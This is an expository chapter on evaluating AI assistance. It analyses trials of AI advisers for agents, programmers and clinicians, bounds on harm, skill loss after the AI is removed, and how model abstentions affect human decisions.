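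Training an adviser on task results can make its advice much better. Polezhaev and colleagues stopped an agent partway through a task, had a 4-billion-parameter adviser write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent finish the task once with each piece. They rewarded the advice that led to success. On MuSiQue, the trained adviser raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%, while the same adviser without training raised it only to 23.3%. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar difference on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use. Their untrained adviser lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 57.8% to 56.1%, while the trained one raised it to 67.8%.

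How much even a trained adviser helps depends on when it speaks. In a separate test on MuSiQue, Polezhaev and colleagues made their adviser speak at a fixed step. Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.8% of the time when the advice came at step three and 30.9% when it came at step four. They can explain some timing effects, such as those that occur when advice arrives after an agent has already committed to the wrong customer record, but not all.

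Koyluoglu's adviser speaks only once, before the agent starts. To train it, Koyluoglu ran the agent with several strategies on each task and recorded which worked best. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Koyluoglu trained the adviser to add nothing when strategies tied. Breaking ties in favour of the quickest strategy instead changed 602 training examples that had taught the adviser to add nothing, and produced a worse adviser.

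The content of the advice also mattered. In a test on 200 WebShop tasks, telling the agent exactly which size or colour button to click raised its score by 8.9 points. General tips on searching lowered it by 5.5 points. Telling the agent to verify the product type and price lowered it by 1.9 points, because the agent rejected suitable products and searched again.

A trained adviser should also have to beat a fixed message that gives the same advice on every task. Koyluoglu made this comparison with a financial research agent on 220 questions. The agent alone met 53.9% of the essential requirements. It met 57.9% when told every time to take figures from the tables in company filings, and 59.9% with the trained adviser. The fixed message therefore produced two thirds of the trained adviser's gain. On another 100 questions, the agent scored 69.1% with the fixed message and 69.2% with the trained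 adviser.

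## Testing AI assistance given to people

Unlike an AI agent, a person can't repeat a task without being influenced by the first attempt. Evaluators therefore compare different people on the same task, or the same people on different tasks, and randomly assign which people or tasks get AI assistance.

Randomising people is simpler, but people differ so much in skill that the trial needs many participants. Randomising tasks removes most of that variation, because everyone works both with the AI and without it, and a dozen participants can supply hundreds of results. However, one task can affect the next. If using an AI on Monday made a programmer slower without it on Tuesday, the AI would look more useful than it is.

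### What two success rates can hide

Both designs produce success rates without AI, P₀, and with it, P₁. Neither produces paired results, so evaluators can't use the paired test described earlier for AI agents. They also can't count the people the AI harmed, meaning those who would have succeeded alone but failed with it. But the two rates do set limits on h, the share of people harmed.

Everyone harmed would have succeeded alone, so h can't exceed P₀. Everyone harmed also fails with the AI, so h can't exceed 1 − P₁. For the lower limit, let g be the share who would fail alone but succeed with the AI. Success changes by g − h, which means that h = P₀ − P₁ + g. Since g can't be negative, h is at least P₀ − P₁, and it can't be below zero either. Together these give

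max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ h ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁).

If success rises from 60% to 64%, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 36%. At the lower limit, the AI helps 4% of people and harms nobody. At the upper limit, it helps 40% and harms 36%, and only 24% succeed with or without it. The agent in the earlier 200-task example had the same two success rates and regressed on 6% of tasks, but the evaluator could know this only because the agent attempted every task in both arms.

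A larger trial would measure P₀ and P₁ more precisely but would not narrow the limits on the share of attempts harmed. Splitting the results into groups can narrow them. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the AI lowers success on them from 90% to 80% but raises success on the hard half from 30% to 48%. The averages are still 60% and 64%, but the AI must have harmed between 10% and 20% of attempts at the easy tasks and between 0% and 30% of attempts at the hard ones, or between 5% and 25% of all attempts.

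The groups have to come from information that doesn't depend on the trial's results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In randomly chosen consultations, an AI listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the doctors' three guesses included the right diagnosis 62.3% of the time without the AI and 74.6% with it. By the limits above, the AI could have harmed between 0% and about 25% of the consultations.

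Cusacovich and colleagues also report that accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the AI on the easiest quarter of cases. If the AI caused the whole drop, it did harm in at least 2% of all consultations. However, they defined a case as easy if the unassisted doctors did well on it, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If doctors get a case right 70% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three unassisted doctors get it right and the case counts as easy. Assisted doctors would then seem to do worse on it even if the AI made no difference. The same selection exaggerates the 43.9-point gain on the hardest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both results only as hypotheses. Difficulty ratings from a separate group of doctors would have avoided the problem.

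As with regressions in agents, some of the attempts that count as harmed would have failed by chance, not because of the AI.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI assistance for programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

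Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Fixing the tasks before the coin toss was an important safeguard. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without more work being done. An AI may write longer code, or a developer may split one change into several. The trial still measured the effect of allowing AI use, since developers could choose not to use it if they didn't expect it to help. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

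The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published its results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

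Both newer estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include no change. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

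Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer submits only the other five to a trial, the trial will find no saving, which is correct for those tasks but not for the developer's work as a whole.

Dropping tasks after the coin toss distorts the comparison more, because the two arms no longer contain similar tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers mostly abandon the long ones, the remaining unassisted tasks will be short, and working without AI will look faster than it is. Time also became hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

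METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates, which seems likely given what was missing. The refusals alone are weaker evidence of a larger saving, because they show that developers prefer to work with AI, but developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them while it slowed them down. METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay (it had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour) or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more might refuse.

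METR's later figures have no comparison group working without AI. From records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated in February that the tool made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, and called this a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people take on extra work that AI lets them do quickly. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but might not have thought it worth building without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

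Claimed productivity gains have grown since then. In a METR investigation published in November 2026, staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little thought. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since one is about individual productivity and the other is about the company's rate of progress, but only a comparison with unassisted work could confirm the first.

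Better models don't guarantee a gain in every workplace. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an October study of robotics developers in industry, found that an AI agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better. The researchers had expected the agent to do best on the tasks most like those in their earlier benchmark-style tests, but it did worst on them. They attributed much of the result to the developers' inexperience with agents. The gap in code quality and readability narrowed from the first day of testing to the second, which fits that explanation, but the gap in how well the software worked mostly remained.

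### When the medical AI is wrong

The average effect of medical advice depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share q of cases, then

change in accuracy = q × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − q) × (loss when it is wrong).

A trial on cases where the AI does unusually well will overstate the benefit of its help, and a trial with many planted errors will overstate the harm. If evaluators report the gain from correct AI answers separately from the loss from incorrect ones, readers can work out the effect for an AI with a different error rate.

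To separate the cases, the evaluator needs to know what the AI would have advised in the unassisted arm. Cusacovich and colleagues ran their AI in that arm without showing the doctors its suggestions. The published counts imply the following accuracy for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, assuming a correct choice always counted as agreeing with a correct suggestion.

| AI's main suggestion | Doctors who couldn't see it | Doctors who could |
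|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The AI seems to have raised doctors' scores by about 18 points when it was right and lowered them by about 18 when it was wrong. It was right more than 60% of the time, so their scores rose overall. If it were right only half the time, gains and losses of this size would cancel out for an average doctor.

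The background run also helps separate errors the AI caused from errors doctors would have made without it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 40% of the time. Hard cases mislead both people and AI, so most of the shared errors would probably have happened anyway. The adjusted difference is 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8, so seeing the suggestion may have had no effect. The separation is imperfect, because the AI based its suggestions on the conversation and doctors who could see its prompts may have asked different questions. The doctors without AI also had no reference works, so the overall gain may not carry over to ordinary practice. The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

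Other researchers have planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
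|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but they don't measure harm as defined here. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. Part of the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists may come from correct suggestions helping them. The experiment does show that experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions.

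In a smaller study from the same review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. These failures weren't abstentions, because when a system marks whatever looks suspicious, an unmarked image means that it found nothing. Readers who take that as an all-clear will do worse on those cancers than they would have done alone. The study used an unusually high share of AI errors, so the size of the drop in a real clinic could be quite different.

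Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by an LLM's errors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI could consult an LLM on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the LLM's advice on three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Because all the physicians had taken the course and had access to the LLM, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect, or whether the bad advice was worse than no advice.

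The way researchers define success can also produce a striking statistic. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each of rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and then with its reasoning as well. Only the less experienced physicians improved. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were about 46 times as high (confidence interval 6 to 5,868). But Yu and colleagues counted an answer as improved only if it contained the right diagnosis, which these lists could not supply. The figure also combines physicians who kept the same answer with physicians who gave up a better one, and only the second group was harmed.

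AI support may still help on average. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include many that the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so missed cancers don't seem to have become more common overall.

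Even this large trial can't show that the women whose cancers are caught by standard screening would also have them caught by AI-supported screening. Standard screening caught 73.8% of cancers, and AI-supported screening caught 80.5%. By the limits derived earlier, standard screening could have caught between 0% and about 20% of all cancers that AI-supported screening would miss.

Results also depend on what the evaluator compares them with. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments, reports a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second finding shows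 that the combination wastes some of the available ability, which is a good reason to consider letting the AI or the person work alone. It doesn't show that AI makes people perform worse, although it is sometimes taken to mean that.

### Accurate advice that ends the search

People can make worse decisions with AI advice even when the advice is right and they interpret it correctly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who gets free advice from an AI, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person weighs the quality of the decision against the effort of gathering information. Chen and colleagues judge only the quality of the decision, because a patient, for example, is affected by a doctor's decision but doesn't share the doctor's effort.

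In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be low-risk, severely ill or unsuited to the treatment. Treatment is worth 1 to a low-risk patient, 3 to a severely ill one and −3 to an unsuited one. The doctor can order tests of any accuracy, at a cost equal to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy.

Suppose an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error but can't tell the other two groups apart. Solving the model with and without this AI gives the following results per 1,000 patients.

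| Patients | Number | Value of treating each | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsuited | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severely ill | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Total value to patients** | | | **364** | **300** |

The AI makes no mistakes, and an additional 14 severely ill patients get treatment, but the patients as a group are worse off. Without the AI, the doctor orders tests mainly to find the severely ill, and those tests also identify many low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. With the AI, the doctor already knows which patients are severely ill. Of the remaining patients, one third are low-risk and two thirds are unsuited to treatment. Perfect information about them would be worth an average of 0.33 per patient but would cost 0.64, and no cheaper test is worth its cost either, so the doctor neither tests nor treats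 them.

The doctor is better off because the value of the decisions minus the cost of testing rises from 120 to 300. Researchers would find nothing wrong with the AI if they only asked doctors whether they liked it, or only checked whether its advice was right.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, whatever the payoffs, because advice can then only make one more likely and the other less so. With three or more, advice can settle one question and leave the person with too little reason to look into another. They also show that whenever harm is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A modest improvement to an AI could therefore make its users' decisions worse.

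The result is purely theoretical, and how often real doctors or office workers behave this way is an open question. In trials, evaluators could record how many tests people order or how many records they open, and check the results for cases where the AI's advice was right but incomplete. Training people to distrust the AI would be the wrong remedy because the advice is true. Making tests cheaper, or requiring some of them regardless of the AI's advice, would address the cause more directly.

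### Performance after the AI is gone

An AI can improve people's results while they have it but leave them doing worse once it is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this with 1,222 participants across three randomised experiments, two on fraction problems and one on reading comprehension.

In the first experiment, some participants could consult GPT-5 on 12 fraction problems. GPT-5 had the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The experimenters then removed it without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The second experiment had the same structure, but with 11 practice problems.

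| | First experiment, AI group | First experiment, control group | Second experiment, AI group | Second experiment, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after AI removed | 57% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, after AI removed | 20% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Participants excluded | 3% | 26% | 12% | 13% |

The last row shows why the second experiment is the better evidence. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who were weak at fractions could pass that check with the AI's help but not without it, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping no longer was. Liu and colleagues report lower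 performance and more giving up in the reading experiment as well.

The AI group may have scored lower after the AI was removed because they had practised less, rather than because the AI had damaged an ability they already had. The control group spent the session practising fractions and saw the solution whenever they got a problem wrong, while many people in the AI group asked for answers and so practised less. The distinction may not matter to a school, since its pupils know less at the end either way, but for an experienced professional, losing a skill is quite different from missing ten minutes of practice.

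How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had AI access but didn't use it solved 89%. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who preferred hints may have been more interested in learning.

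In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two studies with the board games Connect Four and Othello. Players who explained their thinking to an AI assistant tended to do better afterwards without it (a correlation of 0.36), and players who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These are also correlations, so an experiment would have to assign people to one style or the other to test whether the style causes the difference.

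*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports a trial of how AI assistance affects learning on the job. In the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model that could still write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

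Shen and Tamkin grouped the AI users by how they worked with the assistant. The four who had the AI write all the code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to support advice about which style to adopt. The engineers also took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

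There is less evidence about experienced professionals. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Neither the clinics nor the patients were randomised, so a change in which patients came could explain some or all of the fall.

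Evaluators should report performance after the AI's removal as a separate outcome, because it can move in the opposite direction from performance with the AI. How much this matters depends on how often people will have to work without the AI. If an AI raises scores by four points when it is available but lowers them by six when it isn't, people who lack it for more than 40% of their tasks do worse overall. To measure this effect, evaluators have to randomise people and give one group no AI at all. If everyone alternates between working with and without AI, any lasting harm lowers the unassisted results and makes the AI look better.

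Lasting effects would also change the baseline. Suppose people succeed at 60% of tasks alone and 64% with an AI, but after a year of using it they succeed at 54% alone and still 64% with it. A new trial on these people would show a benefit of ten points, up from four, although nobody is doing better than a year ago. The value of the AI's abstentions would also fall from 60% to 54%, because people left to work alone would succeed less often.

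## Measuring what happens after the model abstains

The value of an abstention depends on what happens without the AI's answer. Evaluators often estimate this by measuring how well people do without AI and assuming they will do equally well on any task the AI declines. But the tasks an AI declines tend to be harder than average, and people who know it has declined may behave differently from people who never had an AI.

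Suppose an AI advises on a share k of tasks, and people succeed at a share s of those. It hands over the rest, people succeed at a share h of them, and each handover costs c, measured in the same units as a success. The average value per task is

k·s + (1 − k)(h − c).

The evaluator has to measure h on the tasks where the AI abstains, with people who know that it abstained. Abstaining can also change s, by making people more or less willing to follow the AI's later advice. A trial to measure this effect should randomise people rather than tasks, as with other lasting effects.

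The person who takes over after the model abstains may abstain too, so declined tasks need a separate count. In an experiment with 863 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to AI advice lowered the share of questions people declined by 30 percentage points with no money at stake and by 33 points with money at stake. People used to AI advice may therefore decline less often than people who never had it, even when the AI abstains.

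### When people know that the AI has abstained

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians perform as well when a model abstains and hands them the case as they do without a model. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, and each condition had its own treatment.

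The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For one randomly chosen group, the AI showed its prediction for every condition. For the other, it replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and included a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the predictions chosen for withholding.

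| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

A simulation that scored each abstention at clinicians' unassisted rate would have estimated the benefit of withholding these predictions at 12 points, but the measured benefit was five. The seven-point difference is not statistically significant, though the increase in missed treatments is. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this.

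Clinicians always assessed the unassisted patients first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from the baseline. A third group working without AI throughout would have shown whether it did. Jabbour and colleagues also found that missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two points among those who had. They did not test that difference for significance, and the two groups differed in age and profession.

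Telling people that a model has abstained can also improve their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people 80 wildlife-camera images each and asked whether an animal was present. The AI had deferred on all of the images. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the AI's output, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. When they also saw the AI's doubtful prediction, their accuracy was about 59%.

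Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder on images they knew to be difficult, but the researchers did not record how long people took. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and none for others, which made it easy to read a missing prediction as a "no". The image task had a single question, and the deferral message gave no hint of the answer.

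### The cost of a handover

Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the wildlife images correctly, far above the 58% to 62% that people got right on the deferred ones. The samples and the people differ, but an evaluator who used 96% for h would clearly overestimate how well the handover works.

In the full test set, the AI was right on 58% of the images it deferred. Bondi and colleagues' participants were right on about 66% of the images the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong, which implies they would be right on about 60% of the deferred images in the full test set. Handing over 1,000 of these images would therefore produce about 20 more correct labels and, at up to ten seconds an image, take up to nearly three hours. Experienced volunteers might do better, but the estimate shows why the success rate should be considered together with the time people spend.

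Bondi and colleagues compare those three hours with 302 hours for checking every image by hand. They calculate the 302 hours by assuming ten seconds for each of about 109,000 images, although they allow only one second for an easy image. At one second each, checking the full set would take about 30 hours, so the AI would save roughly 90% of the work instead of 99%.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) measures how much an adviser improves experts' decisions against the time and effort it demands from them. A related poster, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang's *Why We Need Personalized AI-Advisors for Biased Human Decision-Makers*, describes an algorithm for building such advisers. It estimates which advice a particular person will accept, then weighs the losses from that person's decisions against the effort of reconciling the advice with their own judgement.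 By this measure, staying silent can be worthwhile even when the advice would have been right, if the person was going to reach the same answer anyway.

### Whether people follow the next piece of advice

The pretrial-release experiment by Noti and Chen, described earlier, compared five arms. Each of its 1,096 participants estimated the risk posed by 50 defendants. The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

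| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random, about a third of the time | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When a trained program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was more accurate than the person | 0.825 | 72% |

People adopted randomly timed advice more than twice as often as constant advice, even though it was not selected for quality. Within the random arm, people who happened to receive less advice were also more likely to adopt it (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". But people scored better with constant advice than with random advice, so their greater willingness to follow random advice did not make up for its poor timing.

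The trained program also changed the kind of error people made. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people using the program wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who violated their terms, up from 42%. As with the clinicians, the average score doesn't show which errors became more common.

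Participants could not change their answer after an abstention, because their first estimate became final. In their experiment on AI abstention, Wolczynski and colleagues did let people change their answer, and then measured how they treated later advice. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data. They recruited 600 people online and excluded those who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions, leaving 455.

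Each participant made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing $5,000. Every question had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they were right.

Chance assigned 242 of them to an AI that sometimes abstained and 213 to one that always advised. The experiment had three stages:

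- **Decisions 1 and 2:** both groups received ordinary advice.
- **Decisions 3 to 6:** the abstaining AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. On two random decisions, the other AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's choice.
- **Decisions 7 and 8:** both AIs recommended a good option that differed from the participant's choice. Accepting the advice meant switching to it.

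All the advice was sound, so the experiment isolates how participants react when the AI gives no advice. It cannot measure the benefit of withholding bad advice, which is the usual reason for making an AI abstain. The abstention group was also told in the instructions that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, although the AI actually abstained at random.

Wolczynski and colleagues divided participants by how highly they rated their own financial skill. The table shows how often each group accepted advice in the last two decisions. The 95% intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors. The adjusted figures account for differences such as initial confidence and the question asked.

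| Self-rated expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 (−1 to +32) | +16.3 (+2 to +31) |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 (−14 to +3) | −4.3 (−12 to +4) |

The preregistered prediction was that abstention would have a more positive effect on people who considered themselves expert. The evidence for this is fairly good, with an adjusted difference in effect between the groups of about 21 points (interval 4 to 37). The evidence that the self-rated experts gained is weaker, and the loss among the others could easily be chance. The difference between the groups is not significant with a lower cut-off for expertise, though an analysis using the whole scale supports it. Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both arms, so an evaluator who looked only at the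 average would have found no effect.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive burden, the effort of weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgement. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with abstention. The other participants reported 2.81 in both arms. Reduced burden probably explains only a small part of the effect. In the study's own analysis, it accounts for 2.3 points of the higher acceptance among self-rated experts (interval 0.3 to 6.2), out of a difference of about 15. Participants also rated the burden after finishing, so their earlier decisions to accept or reject advice could have influenced the rating.

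Another possible explanation is that constant advice irritated people by contradicting them. In the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with participants about three times in the constant-advice arm and once in the abstention arm. Among self-rated experts with constant advice, those who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but this group had only 55 people, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A control AI that confirmed good choices would have separated the effect of silence from the effect of not being contradicted.

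An exploratory analysis found that abstention had a more positive effect on final accuracy among self-rated experts than among other participants. In the last two decisions, the experts' final answers were right 87% of the time in the abstention arm and 78% with constant advice, while the other participants' were right 85% and 90% of the time. However, the experts in the abstention arm were already ahead, 71% to 65%, before seeing the advice.

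The decisions during which the AI abstained also matter. In decisions three to six, final accuracy was 83% with the abstaining AI and 91% with constant advice, because the abstaining AI had withheld good advice. Participants with the abstaining AI also spent an average of 23 seconds on each decision after its message appeared, compared with 43 seconds under constant advice. Over all eight decisions, the published averages imply that abstention made little difference to self-rated experts, who were right about 84% of the time with constant advice and 85% with abstention, but lowered everyone else's accuracy by about five points, from 92%. An AI that withheld mainly bad advice could do better for both groups, but testing that would require a different experiment.

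### Abstentions that come with a reason

An abstention that says only "No advice available" doesn't help the next person proceed. A clarifying question also counts as an abstention, but it can tell the user what to supply. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and then identify the problem. One example asks for x² + y without defining y, so the model should point out that y is missing.

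| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong or missing clarification | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the correct clarification | 1 |

The model earned another point for following the required format. Under this scoring rule, a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than an abstention. The rule therefore encourages the model to identify incomplete questions, but not to abstain when a complete question is too hard for it.

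Liang and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions. Another model judged whether each clarification matched a reference.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and identified the problem | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Trained without the clarification reward | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% |
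| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% |

The clarification reward added only about five points to the share of problems identified. Much of the skill came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned from worked examples. Liang and colleagues' claim that training preserved performance on answerable questions is true relative to the original model, but including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about ten points.

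The results show that the model's clarifications improved, but they don't show whether it solved more problems, because nobody supplied the missing information afterwards. If users always replied to a correct clarification with the missing detail, and the model then did as well as on other answerable questions, about 32% of the incomplete questions (0.551 × 0.572) would end in a right answer. The real share would be lower, because some of the test questions can't be answered even with a user's help.

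In a system of several agents, an agent that abstains can give its reason to another AI. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for merchants on the shopping platform Shopify, in which a coordinating agent passes each request to a specialised sub-agent. They trained two sub-agents to decline requests they couldn't handle and to give the coordinator one of four reasons, with a short explanation. The reasons were that the request was ambiguous, lacked necessary information, needed a function the sub-agent didn't have, or belonged to a different sub-agent.

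In one case, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The old sub-agent searched customer tags for those words, and the assistant reported that no such customers existed. The new sub-agent told the coordinator that it had no filters for age or gender, and the assistant offered to search by purchases or location instead.

Xie and colleagues scored 4,000 sub-agent responses. A program first checked that the output was valid, and an AI judge then checked that it suited the request. A correct abstention counted as a pass. The pass rate rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. It was 70.5% when the sub-agents received only the list of reasons in their instructions. Almost all the improvement came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The pass rate barely changed for the analytics sub-agent, where fewer than 2% of requests called for abstention.

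Because an abstention can count as a pass, the pass rate could rise without the assistant completing any more requests. Xie and colleagues therefore had outside experts rate the assistant's final responses to 2,000 real requests. The experts judged 84% of responses successful with the new sub-agents and 71.5% with the old ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An automated score for whole conversations rose by only 3%.

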